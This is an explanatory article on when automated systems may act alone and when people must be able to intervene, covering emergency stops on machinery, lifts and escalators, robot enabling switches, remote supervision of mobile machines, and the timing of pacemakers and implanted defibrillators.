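# Human-in-the-loop safety switches: when automated systems may run alone and when a person must be able to intervene

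## What it means for a person to be able to intervene

Many machines act without anyone directing them, and most have some way for a person to step in, such as a red button, a brake pedal or a switch in a control room. Engineers and regulators call the wider practice human oversight. Few people mind that some machines have no such control.

A driver cannot cancel a car's front airbag, although the bag comes out fast enough to injure or even kill someone who sits too close. According to the US road safety agency NHTSA, a control unit signals an inflator in a moderate or severe crash, an igniter starts a chemical reaction, and gas fills the bag in less than a twentieth of a second.

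A lift also runs by itself, but it has a stop switch. New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Car emergency switch* requires one in the car of every new direct-connected electric lift. The switch must cut the power, apply the brake and stop the car, independently of the ordinary controls. Florida Administrative Code's *Emergency Stop Switches and In-Car Stop Switches* limits who can use the switch. It allows the ordinary kind in solid-walled passenger lifts only if they date from before 14 May 1979. In newer ones, the switch needs a key or sits behind a locked cover. Lifts with perforated walls, where a hand could presumably get caught, must still have the ordinary switch. According to LEIA's *Stop switches* (2019), a notice from the British lift trade body, the European lift standard puts stop switches in the pit, on the roof of the car, in the pulley room and at the machine, which are places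 where maintenance staff work.

When may an automated system act with nobody able to stop it, and when must a person be able to intervene? Where intervention is possible, who may intervene, and what makes it effective?

### Stopping, overriding and taking over

"Intervening" covers several acts. An *emergency stop* is a control that halts a machine with a single human action, such as pressing the red button on a bench saw. An *override* is a human command that replaces or blocks the automatic one. The system may keep running, as when a motorist presses the accelerator while cruise control is holding the speed. A *takeover* is the transfer of control from the automatic system to a person during operation, as when a driver takes the wheel from a lane-keeping system. The ISO specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers both the process of transferring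 control and its cost.

A system's *fallback* is what it does by itself when it cannot carry on normally and nobody has taken over. A delivery robot that loses contact with its remote operator, for example, might pull to the side of the pavement and wait.

Waiting works for the robot because standing still is harmless, or nearly so. A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm, as a saw can when its blade is at rest. A *fail-safe* system goes to its safe state when a part breaks or the power fails, whether or not anyone is paying attention. Lifts are a familiar example, and Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, describes the triply redundant safety systems that keep them from falling even if they lose power or their cables break. A *fail-operational* system has to keep working after a fault because stopping would itself be dangerous.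 An airliner's flight controls are one example. Switching them off at cruising height would endanger the passengers, so giving them an emergency stop button would create a hazard.

Whether a state is safe also depends on the harm being considered. A lift stopped between floors won't fall, but a passenger who needs a doctor can't get out. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) therefore requires that any means of override and shutdown not harm the crew or the vehicle when used.

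### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until that person approves. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. A person is *out of the loop* if the system acts and nobody can step in before the action takes effect.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, add a fourth arrangement and consider which arrangement suits which tasks in critical infrastructure, such as power, water and transport. They assign full automation, with the human out of the loop, to routine running and to immediate physical stabilisation, such as balancing the load on a grid within milliseconds or preventing electrical failures from cascading. People are too slow for such stabilisation, and Sharma and Pursiainen accept their absence provided that the design and its safeguards assure safety. Human on the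 loop suits predictive maintenance and steady operation, where the system is stable but might misread a physical anomaly. Human in the loop suits restoring and reconfiguring a service, where a wrong decision could do major physical, social or environmental harm, so a person should have control before anything happens.

Their fourth mode is *human in command*. People set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and the AI works only within them. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend this mode for crises such as large-scale infrastructure failures or cyber-warfare, where somebody has to answer politically and legally for the trade-offs.

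They treat the four as ideal types, and a single grid may well use several at once. Their version of full automation rules out only *routine* human intervention, so an engineer may still step in occasionally. In the stricter sense, people are "out of the loop" when nobody could have stopped a particular action before it took effect. This is true of an airbag, which deploys too fast for anyone to intervene. A thermostat in an empty house also runs unattended, but there are usually hours to step in before the pipes freeze.

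Human in command also helps explain how people can keep authority over a system that acts too fast for them to interrupt. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, a handbook chapter that builds partly on Shneiderman's work, insists that people keep ultimate authority over AI systems. Nobody exercises that authority during a crash when a device acts in fifty milliseconds, so if the principle is to hold, the authority has to lie with the people who set the firing threshold beforehand and those who can recall the cars afterwards.

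Human-on-the-loop oversight, in which the machine does the work and a person stands by, is demanding for that person. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that oversight often means long stretches of passive monitoring, and that people are poorly suited to it because their vigilance fades.

A finer and much older classification comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators. In the condensed form that most people know, it has ten levels:

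- At level 1 the computer offers no help and the person does everything.
- At levels 2 to 4 it offers a complete set of options, then a narrowed-down few, then a single suggestion.
- At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- At level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead.
- At levels 7 to 9 it acts first. It then informs the person always (7), only on request (8), or only if it decides to (9).
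- At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

Level 5 is human in the loop. Level 6 is harder to classify because it includes both a two-second and a two-hour window for a veto, which are almost entirely different for safety purposes. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told. They don't specify whether the person can still halt an action already under way, which is the purpose of a stop button.

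### One scale or two

Shneiderman objects to putting human control and computer automation at opposite ends of a single scale, where more of one means less of the other. He thinks this scale, which he admits his own textbook repeated, led designers to believe they must choose a point on it. He argues that good design can provide plenty of both, so he draws separate axes for automation and human control.

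Shneiderman's example of hospital pain relief shows that automation and human control can vary separately. A plain morphine drip that delivers a fixed amount has little automation and gives the patient little control. Adding body sensors and letting the machine choose the doses increases automation without changing the patient's control. Giving the patient a trigger to squeeze instead increases control with very little automation, apart from an interlock that blocks a further dose for six to ten minutes and caps the total over one to four hours. The interlock lets the machine override the patient, for good reason. The pump Shneiderman wants has the trigger as well as software that fits the dose to the patient and the disease, with a control centre that monitors hundreds of pumps.

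For safety switches, the two-axis picture seems clearly better than the line, because a stop button adds human control without reducing automation until somebody presses it. But the axes have no units, and Shneiderman says objective measures of control and autonomy still need to be developed, so where a product sits on his chart remains a matter of judgement.

He doesn't want every product to combine high automation with high human control. He places airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and defensive weapons in the corner of the chart with high automation and low human control, because they must act too quickly for a person to intervene. Because failure can do so much harm, he adds, they need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring once they are in wide use.

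A lack of time means that a person cannot help at that moment, but it doesn't establish that the machine is fit to act alone. Shneiderman lists defensive weapons among the things that must act too fast for people. Yet the disasters he blames on excessive autonomy include the Patriot missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War, alongside the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The case for letting a machine act alone also depends on another condition he gives for the same corner of the chart, that people understand the task well and can predict it. Skid control on a normal road meets this condition, while telling friend from foe in a war zone is a much weaker candidate.

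### Time available and time needed

Whether there is time is at least something one can try to calculate. The *time available* is how long it takes before harm becomes unavoidable. The *time needed* is how long a person takes to notice, understand, decide and act. A human override can help only if

time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act.

With an airbag, a person would have at most about a twentieth of a second to intervene. Even on the generous assumption that the driver could complete all four steps, including pressing the button, in a fifth of a second, that would take four times too long.

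In a hypothetical chemical plant, a tank is filling too fast and will overflow twelve minutes after the high-level alarm sounds. The operator, who is on the phone, takes one minute to notice the alarm, three to check that the level is really rising and the sensor hasn't failed, one to decide to close the inlet, and four to reach the outdoor valve and turn it. This takes nine minutes in total, so the operator can prevent the overflow with three minutes to spare. If the tank were going to overflow eight minutes after the alarm, the same operator would close the valve a minute too late, even without making a mistake.

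An earlier alarm increases the time available, and a motor on the valve cuts most of the last four minutes from the time needed. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* similarly includes a requirement that a warning of impending automation failure take account of how long the user needs to adjust.

Real operators don't take exactly nine minutes, of course. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method that deals with this, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *The NRC's New Human Reliability Analysis Method IDHEAS-ECA*, set out. They break a human task into detection, understanding, decision-making and action, plus coordination where several teams have to work together (one more item for the right-hand side of the sum). They then keep two kinds of failure apart. One is the probability that the time needed exceeds the time available, P<sub>t</sub>. The other is the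 probability that people get the task wrong even though they have enough time, P<sub>c</sub>. The overall probability of failure is

P = 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>).

In the tank example, suppose the time the operator needs is normally distributed, with a mean of nine minutes and a standard deviation of two, and that an operator with enough time still makes a fatal mistake in 5% of cases. (All these figures are made up for illustration.) The operator will need more than twelve minutes about 7% of the time, so the override fails with probability 1 − (0.95 × 0.933), or about 11%. Fitting the motor cuts the last step from four minutes to one, which lowers P<sub>t</sub> to roughly 0.1% and the total to just over 5%. Almost all the remaining failures are mistakes, which more time would reduce only by making the operator less hurried, an effect that Xing and colleagues count under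 P<sub>c</sub>.

The method's weak point is its estimate of how long people take, and the spread of those times matters as much as the average. If the tank left exactly nine minutes, the average time the operator needs, the operator would run out of time in half of all cases. The NRC has funded Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate parts of the method's technical basis, including ways to determine the probability that an operator needs more time than is available.

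A person needs enough time to make a useful override, but time alone is not enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risk, also lists usable evidence, the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome as things a reviewer needs. Where these are missing, approval becomes largely a formality. Gaube and colleagues describe a worse arrangement, which makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it, and so leads everyone else to believe a human is in control.

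The person also has to judge better than the machine, at least in the cases where they step in. Suppose a controller gets 98 of 100 decisions right. Its supervisor has ample time and corrects both bad ones, but also overrides five good ones by mistake, so the number of errors rises from two to five. With only one mistaken override, it would have fallen to one. Gaube and colleagues call intervening on bad outputs while leaving sound ones alone "synergy", and they rank it as more demanding than taking over after a breakdown or detecting errors.

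Treating all errors as equal can be badly misleading when judging a stop button. Stopping a bench saw needlessly wastes a minute of work, while failing to stop it when needed can lead to the loss of a hand. If a system can reach a safe state quickly and easily, a stop button may be well worth having even when nine out of ten presses are mistaken. With an aircraft's flight controls, a single needless stop could cause an accident.

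## The emergency stop on machines, robots and escalators

Most factory machines, such as bench saws, are safe when stopped. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), also known as ISO 13850, sets the international rules for their emergency stop buttons. It covers machines driven by any form of energy, except hand-held and hand-operated machines and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, for example because the ordinary off switch stops the machine just as fast.

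### From the button to the motor

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that, under the standard, a single human action must start the emergency stop, and the stop must override all other functions. A worker therefore doesn't have to unlock a screen or confirm a choice, and a start command from the machine's computer cannot cancel the stop.

The button is normally a red mushroom-shaped head on a yellow background, big enough to hit with a palm. Once pressed, it stays down until somebody twists or pulls it out. Releasing it must not restart the machine. ILO's *Devices for Controlling, Isolating and Switching Energy* (2011), an encyclopaedia entry from the International Labour Organization, requires a separate, deliberate start command after the reset. This is especially important on a long production line, where the person who releases the button at one end may not see a colleague reaching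 into the other.

During normal operation, current flows through the button's contacts, and pressing the button interrupts it. The ILO entry recommends signalling danger by interruption because it is more reliable. A broken wire then has the same effect as a press, so the circuit is fail-safe for that fault. This doesn't help if the contacts have welded together, which sometimes happens when they switch heavy currents. If only a spring pulled them apart, the machine would keep running after the button was pressed. The button's plunger therefore forces the contacts open through rigid parts.

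A short circuit could still carry current around the button. On machines that can cause serious injury, engineers usually fit two sets of contacts and wire each separately to a safety relay, which stops the machine if either circuit opens. If only one opens, the relay also blocks the next start until someone finds the fault. Without this check, the first fault could go unnoticed for years, leaving the machine to rely on a single circuit.

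Suppose each channel fails to open once in 1,000 presses. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million presses. But the failures aren't independent if one accident can cause both, such as a forklift truck crushing both cables against the same post. The ILO entry therefore calls for redundancy that is monitored and as diverse as possible wherever single components aren't reliable enough.

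An emergency stop does not make it safe to climb inside the machine. The ILO entry describes a different device for that, an isolator, which disconnects the energy supply in a way that people can verify. Trained staff also have to release stored energy, such as pressure in a hydraulic cylinder, and check that none remains.

### Three ways to stop

Cutting the power isn't always the quickest way to stop a machine. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories:

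| Category | What happens | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once | Yes |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then the power goes off | Yes |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control and the power stays on | No |

Category 0 depends on the fewest parts, so it suits a small conveyor that halts almost as soon as its motor loses power. A heavy spindle might coast for forty seconds after losing power, but stop in three seconds if its motor brakes it before the power is cut. Category 1 is therefore safer for the spindle, even though the power stays on a little longer.

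The stop must not create a hazard of its own either. The ILO entry gives the examples of releasing a clamp or switching off a magnet that holds a workpiece, which could then fly off or fall. (In some chemical plants any abrupt stop is dangerous, and operators have to shut the process down in a set order.)

A category 2 stop suits a robot arm that pauses while somebody collects a part, because the robot can resume immediately. But its motors still have power, so a fault in the controls could set it moving again. That risk is acceptable in a routine pause with other protection in place, but not when somebody's arm is in the robot's way.

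### Why the guard comes first

Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop supplements guards and other protective measures and never replaces them. The ILO entry likewise reserves it for hazards that neither design nor other precautions can prevent. The reason is mostly arithmetic, which is set out in another standard, ISO 13855.

ISO 13855 tells engineers how far from a dangerous part to place a device that detects people, such as a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when a hand breaks one. In its familiar form, the formula is

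S = K × T + C.

S is the minimum distance from the light curtain to the danger. K is the speed at which a person or a hand approaches. T is the total time from detection to standstill, and C is an extra distance that allows for how far a hand can reach through the curtain before the curtain detects it.

Consider a metal press with a light curtain that detects anything at least 30 mm thick. The standard sets K at 2,000 mm per second for a reaching hand over short distances, and for this kind of curtain C is 8 × (30 − 14), or 128 mm. Suppose the curtain takes 0.02 seconds to react, the relay 0.01 and the press 0.12, so that T is 0.15 seconds. Then

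S = 2,000 × 0.15 + 128 = 428 mm.

The light curtain must stand at least 428 mm from the press tools. If wear makes the brake take 0.03 seconds longer to stop the press, the minimum distance grows to 488 mm, and a curtain bolted at 428 mm is too close even though it still works.

Now replace the curtain with a colleague at a stop button. Suppose, generously, that the colleague notices the hand, understands the danger and hits the button in one second. Keeping the other figures gives a T of about 1.15 seconds. Beyond half a metre the standard allows the slower walking speed of 1,600 mm per second for K, so S becomes 1,600 × 1.15 + 128, or 1,968 mm. The press operator would have to work almost two metres from the tools. (ISO 13855 doesn't propose this use of the formula, of course.)

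The machine must be still by the time a hand reaches the danger, which takes (S − C)/K seconds. The formula expresses this requirement as a distance. The distance is practical because the calculation does not have to include a person's reaction time.

The button is still worth fitting. If someone has removed a guard, or rollers have caught a sleeve and are drawing in the arm, pressing the button won't prevent the accident but may well keep it from getting worse. For this reason the ILO entry calls for a button that the endangered person can operate and that others can also reach.

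### Inside the robot's fence

Industrial robots normally work behind a fence with a locked or monitored gate. The fence doesn't protect a person who has to go inside to teach the robot its movements or find out why it keeps dropping parts. That person carries a portable control panel with an emergency stop and a *three-position enabling switch*, which they have to hold halfway in for the robot to move.

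Letting go of the switch stops the robot, and so does squeezing it all the way. The designers chose this because some people drop what they are holding when startled, while others clench their fists. After a full squeeze, easing back to the middle doesn't restart the robot. The person has to release the switch completely and start over.

ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, combines the switch with a speed limit of 250 mm per second for this kind of manual work. If the person takes a second to react, the arm travels up to 25 cm. At a production speed of 2 metres per second, it would travel 2 metres, too far for most people to dodge. The ILO entry describes the same approach for machinery in general, with reduced speed or power during setup and, as a rule, an immediate stop when nobody is attending the panel.

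An enabling switch also deals with a weakness of the red button, which is that the machine keeps running if the person who should press it faints or freezes. The machine runs only while somebody holds the enabling switch. Few people would want to hold a switch through an eight-hour shift, so the method suits short jobs near the danger rather than ordinary production.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 replaced the 2011 edition and incorporated guidance on robots that share a space with people, which ISO had previously published as a separate specification. These robots may slow down and stop as a person approaches, or keep their force low enough that contact doesn't injure. The revision applies the term "collaborative" to the whole application rather than to the robot, which seems right because an arm that can bump into people harmlessly while holding a sponge could injure them while holding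 a knife. The revision also gives more detailed requirements for safety functions and adds cybersecurity, since a speed limit doesn't protect people if an intruder can change it over the network.

### Mobile machines with a distant supervisor

A driverless tractor has no fence around it, and the nearest person who knows how it works may be several fields away. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from January 2027 and requires such autonomous mobile machinery to have, where relevant, a *supervisory function* that lets a person follow it from a distance. According to CEMA, the trade association of Europe's farm machinery makers, the machine must send the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor must be able to stop and restart it.

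The regulation doesn't require the supervisor to watch all the time, but the machine may not operate with the supervisory function switched off. It limits the supervisor to stopping and starting the machine and moving it to a safe position, and allows these actions only while the supervisor can see the machine and its surroundings, directly or through a camera. The regulation treats remote driving separately.

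A remote supervisor provides human-on-the-loop oversight, which is too slow to protect someone who steps in front of the machine. Suppose a field robot moves at 2 metres per second and its supervisor takes ten seconds to read an alert, check the camera and press stop. The robot covers 20 metres in that time, even if the network adds no delay. Its own sensors and brakes have to stop it when a child is in its path, as a light curtain stops a press when someone reaches in. The supervisor is more useful when the robot is stuck or keeps stopping for a reason its software can't identify.

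The regulation also keeps the old rule for machinery in general, that emergency stops back up other safeguards and don't replace them.

### A button that anyone may press

The person who presses an escalator's emergency stop button is usually a stranger with no training. Perez, a law professor who studies how societies stop dangerous systems, treats the escalator as the simplest case because the danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and pressing it is generally safe. EU law on high-risk AI also calls for a stop button or something like it, so how well the escalator button works is relevant to AI too.

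Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, just outside Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez, drawing on press reports of the surveillance video, writes that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), experts and the man's family asked why the transit authority, the MBTA, had taken more than 22 minutes to reach him.

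Some of the riders may have been callous, but the two who pulled at him had noticed the problem and decided to help. They either didn't know about the button or didn't think of it. Perez also cites research by Richard Philpot and colleagues, who studied CCTV footage and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. A fight is harder to misread than a man lying at the foot of an escalator before dawn, so the comparison is loose, but the finding is evidence against the idea that strangers generally do nothing.

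The MBTA then ran a campaign reminding riders that they could stop an escalator with the button. On 31 July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. According to the Boston television station WHDH (2026), the rider ahead of her pressed the button, and the woman injured her hand. Perez estimates that the escalator took about two minutes to stop.

The campaign may well have helped, but two accidents can't establish that. The woman in July had another rider directly in front of her, while the riders in February passed on a parallel staircase. People had also found the button without a campaign. CBS News' *MBTA Says Inspectors Checked Escalator 3 Weeks Before It Malfunctioned* reports that a passenger found and hit the red button when an escalator at Boston's Back Bay station suddenly ran backwards in 2021, an accident that sent nine people to hospital. The emergency was presumably obvious,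 since passengers were screaming and falling over one another.

Pressing the stop quickly can make a large difference. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes a June 2026 accident in which an escalator caught someone's loose clothing, passers-by pressed the stop, and the person was unhurt. But even staff need time to respond. After a fall at Rhode Island Avenue station in Washington, the station manager took about 57 seconds to stop the escalators, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2026). That is a respectable response time for a person, but it is hundreds of times slower than the light curtain and press in the example above.

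Perez explains that Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising the emergency stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. London fines people who use an emergency system without reasonable cause, but a fine only works if someone can identify the culprit, which is difficult when anyone can press the button. The same difficulty can leave an injured rider without compensation. In a 1997 Maryland case that Perez cites, the court would not infer from the accident alone that the escalator's operator was to blame.

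A gentler stop would make pranks less harmful. Washington's escalators had one for ordinary halts, a "glide stop" that brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). But that extra distance could be fatal for someone whose collar is caught in the machinery, so the emergency stop has to be abrupt. Even with an abrupt stop, conspicuous buttons seem the better choice. A needless stop can hurt people, but the worse recorded outcome involved a hidden button. A proper comparison would need counts of falls from false stops, which Perez doesn't give.

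### When stopping costs too much

Riders at Davis station risked nothing by pressing the button, except perhaps embarrassment. A worker who stops a production line may lose an hour of output and have to explain it to a manager. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people tend to avoid an emergency stop when it causes a costly interruption and a slow restart. Instead, they let the process run or find a workaround that may break the rules.

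His alternative is *intervenability*, which means that people can change what a system does for a limited time or a single case while it stays active in the background. The normal process then resumes. Herrmann's main example is a lorry's automatic emergency brake, which can respond when the driver doesn't want it to because a car joining the motorway has pulled in close ahead. Some drivers therefore switch the brake off near junctions and occasionally forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the brake for a preset time, then turn it back on and signal that it had done so.

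Other interventions give the person more to do. Herrmann suggests that the driver of a self-parking car might pause the manoeuvre while a group of small children walks past, take the wheel briefly to keep the car off the soil around a tree, or tell the car to keep a greater distance from the tree this once. He ranks six levels of intervention by how much planning they demand, from a simple pause up to changes that affect several connected processes. If people keep making the same intervention, such as suspending the brake at every junction because its settings are wrong, he thinks someone should change the system permanently.

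The argument is plausible, and the behaviour is familiar from people who take the battery out of an oversensitive smoke alarm. But Herrmann doesn't measure how often people avoid stop buttons. He derived his six levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and ran no experiments of his own. He notes that no empirical studies have yet established what an intervention interface needs.

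Herrmann's proposal also conflicts with the rules for emergency stops. Herrmann wants the system to resume by itself, or at least to be able to, so that nobody forgets to turn it back on, but the ILO entry forbids an automatic restart after an emergency stop. Both make sense for their own examples. The lorry's brake is a protective device, so the lorry is safer once it comes back on. A press that restarted after thirty seconds could crush the person who had stopped it. A timer is therefore a good idea for systems that are dangerous to leave off, but a very bad one for machines whose movement is the danger.

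A temporary intervention also leaves the power on, like a category 2 stop, so it can't replace the emergency stop on a dangerous machine. It could still make the emergency stop more useful. A worker who can pause a line for twenty seconds to straighten a crooked box has less reason to reach past a guard while the line is moving.

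## Pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and insulin pumps

A pacemaker, unlike an industrial press, can kill someone if it stops. It is an implant that sends small electrical pulses to the heart when the heart's rhythm is too slow. An implanted defibrillator, or ICD, treats dangerously fast rhythms, with a shock if necessary, and most models can also pace a slow heart. Neither device has a stop button for the patient. Users can stop an automated insulin pump, and people with diabetes usually have enough time to do so.

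### One pacemaker cycle

Take a simple pacemaker with a single wire, or lead, in one of the heart's lower chambers. A doctor has set it to 60 beats a minute, so the longest gap it allows between beats is 60,000 / 60, or 1,000 milliseconds. Its cycle runs like this:

1. A heartbeat, natural or paced, sets a timer to zero.
2. For roughly the first 300 milliseconds the pacemaker does not respond to electrical signals from the heart, which keeps it from counting one beat twice.
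3. It then senses for a natural beat. If one comes at 800 milliseconds, the timer returns to zero and the pacemaker sends no pulse.
4. If no beat has come by 1,000 milliseconds, the pacemaker sends a pulse lasting about half a millisecond. The heart muscle contracts and the timer starts again.

A heart with no rhythm of its own needs 86,400 of these pulses a day. A person approving each pulse would have less than a second to do it, so Shneiderman counts pacemakers among the systems that leave no time for human intervention.

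Switching the pacemaker off isn't safe for every patient either. Özkartal, Demarchi and colleagues (2022), in *Perioperative Management of Patients with Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, define a patient as pacing-dependent if no natural rhythm appears with the pacemaker turned down to 30 beats a minute, or one beat every two seconds. If such a patient's pacemaker stopped, the heart could stop too, and the patient would faint within about ten seconds. A patient whose heart only pauses now and then might notice nothing for days. Özkartal and colleagues advise testing for dependence before surgery if the last check-up was more than six months ago.

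### From a racing heart to a shock

Defibrillators exist chiefly to stop ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver and pump almost no blood. The device has to recognise this rhythm, store enough energy for a shock and deliver it, all within seconds.

Boersma, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, followed patients with a newer kind of defibrillator, whose lead runs under the breastbone instead of through a vein. By default, the device detects fibrillation when 30 of 40 beats come less than 320 milliseconds apart, a heart rate above about 188 beats per minute. This rule tolerates some missed beats, which is useful because the electrical signals in fibrillation can be very weak.

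Suppose the heart is fibrillating and produces a signal every 200 milliseconds, so thirty signals take six seconds. The device then charges a capacitor, because its battery can't deliver a shock directly. If charging takes eight seconds and the fibrillation continues, the shock comes about 14 seconds after it began, by which time the patient has probably lost consciousness.

Many defibrillators first try to stop fast, regular rhythms with *antitachycardia pacing*, a short burst of pulses slightly faster than the heart is beating. This can work without the pain of a shock. In the registry that Boersma and colleagues analysed, pacing ended 60 of 87 such episodes. Shocks ended all 61 dangerous episodes in which the device delivered them, although two episodes took two shocks and two took three.

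During fibrillation, the chance of survival drops by roughly a tenth with every minute without a shock, so waiting for a doctor to approve each shock remotely would be dangerous. If the doctor took two minutes to answer the alert, read the trace and approve, the patient would lose a good part of that chance, even if the network connection held. The patient can't give approval instead while unconscious. Remote approval would still be more workable for shocks than for pacing pulses, because a person in fibrillation can survive for several minutes.

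A device can wait for a person's approval when the abnormal rhythm is less urgent. Fibrillation in the heart's upper chambers is unpleasant but rarely kills quickly, and some implants of the 1990s and 2000s let patients choose when to trigger the shock to stop it. The hardware was much the same as in an ordinary defibrillator, but asking for the patient's consent was practical because the patient had hours to give it.

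### How often defibrillators shock wrongly

A wrong shock is one the device gives when no dangerous rhythm is present. The patient is usually awake and feels it. Common causes are a harmless fast rhythm from the upper chambers, electrical noise from muscles or equipment, and *oversensing*, in which the device counts other signals from the heart as extra beats.

A conventional transvenous defibrillator has a lead that runs through a vein into the heart, while a subcutaneous one has a lead just under the skin. *Subcutaneous versus transvenous implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* (Muhammad, Jamileh and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison of the two designs, combines individual patient data from two randomised trials. Within four years, 9.6% of patients with a subcutaneous device had received at least one wrong shock, against 6.3% with a transvenous device. Compared with the transvenous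 group, more of the wrong shocks in the subcutaneous group were caused by oversensing and noise, and fewer by fast rhythms from the heart's upper chambers.

The transvenous device is not necessarily the better choice for everyone. In the larger of the two trials, the subcutaneous device led to about 52 fewer lead problems per 1,000 patients over four years, but in the combined analysis about 33 more patients received a wrong shock with it. Muhammad and colleagues rate the certainty of both findings as low.

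For the device with a lead under the breastbone, Boersma and colleagues put the risk of a wrong shock at 7.1% in the first year alone. The risk of a first *correct* shock was 5.9%, so a patient was about as likely to receive a wrong first shock as a right one. The rate had been 9.8% in an earlier trial of the device, before its maker, Medtronic, added software to reduce one type of oversensing. (Several of the registry's authors work for Medtronic.)

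Rates of wrong shocks differ a lot between studies, partly because the patients and settings do. *Subcutaneous defibrillator (S-ICD)*, a German review from 2025, gives a one-year rate of 3.1% for UNTOUCHED, a study of 1,111 people with subcutaneous devices and standardised settings. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* (2026), which covers 14 years, reports a higher figure for children. In that study, 22% of patients had wrong shocks, some of them during exercise, when a child's heart naturally beats very fast.

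A human supervisor with a veto could in principle prevent many of these shocks, but might well do more harm than good if they blocked ten wrong shocks and delayed one necessary shock. A wrong shock hurts and frightens a patient, but missing a necessary one can be fatal. Better detection and giving the heart a little longer to recover by itself both avoid this trade-off.

### What happened when defibrillators waited longer

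For years, doctors set defibrillators to act quickly. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* (2022), they believed that fast treatment was necessary to stop patients deteriorating or dying, and accepted that this meant more wrong shocks.

The MADIT-RIT trial, reported in 2012, tested that belief. It enrolled 1,500 people who were receiving a defibrillator as a precaution and had not yet had a dangerous heart rhythm. It randomly assigned them to one of three device settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years.

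| Setting | At 170–199 beats a minute | At 200 or more | Patients with wrong treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 1 second | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | Record only | Treat after 2.5 seconds | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | Treat after 60 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds (2.5 seconds from 250 upwards) | 5% | 4.9% |

Compared with the conventional setting, the high-rate setting cut the risk of a first wrong treatment by 79% and the delayed setting by 76%. "Treatment" here includes antitachycardia pacing, which made up most of the wrong treatment in the conventional group, so the 20% is not a rate of wrong shocks and isn't comparable with the figures above.

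The high-rate setting cut the risk of death by 55% (95% confidence interval 15% to 76%). The delayed setting cut it by an estimated 44%, but the interval just included no effect. These reductions are surprising, since one would expect a slower rescue device to save fewer people. Only 74 people died in the trial, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

It is also not entirely clear why fewer people died. A plausible explanation is that unnecessary pacing and shocks sometimes do harm, for example by turning a tolerable rhythm into a dangerous one. Treatments that counted as correct also became rarer under the new settings, evidently because many fast rhythms stop on their own if the device waits a few more seconds.

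The trial led Bruce Wilkoff, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, to recommend "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy" as a general rule. He accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms, but thought patients would still do better overall. Stuart's news report on the results, *AHA*, quotes his editorial.

The trial is a warning that people can underestimate the time available to intervene as well as overestimate it. Engineers and doctors had treated a heart rate of 180 as an emergency that left 2.5 seconds to act, but most patients could tolerate a full minute. An alert person could press a button in that time, although nobody has shown that patients would do so wisely, and most of the benefit of the longer delay already comes without their involvement.

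Later practice followed the trial. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* (2019) recommends either of the trial's two new settings or the similar settings from the ADVANCE III trial. In the study of children, wrong shocks fell rapidly after doctors raised the detection rates and lengthened the delays in 2013 and 2014, and the devices still treated the life-threatening rhythms.

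### Who controls an implant that nobody can interrupt

The doctor who chooses these settings has much more control than anyone could have during an episode. The doctor uses a programmer, a computer that communicates with the implant through the skin, to set the pacing rate, the heart rate that triggers treatment, how long the device waits before treating, and which treatments it tries. This is the human-in-command arrangement applied to a single patient.

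The newer settings only help people with older defibrillators if somebody reprograms their devices. According to the 2022 reprogramming study, far more people carry an older defibrillator than receive a new one in any given year. A patient whose device dates from before the trials could keep the old settings, which trigger treatment too quickly, until a doctor changes them.

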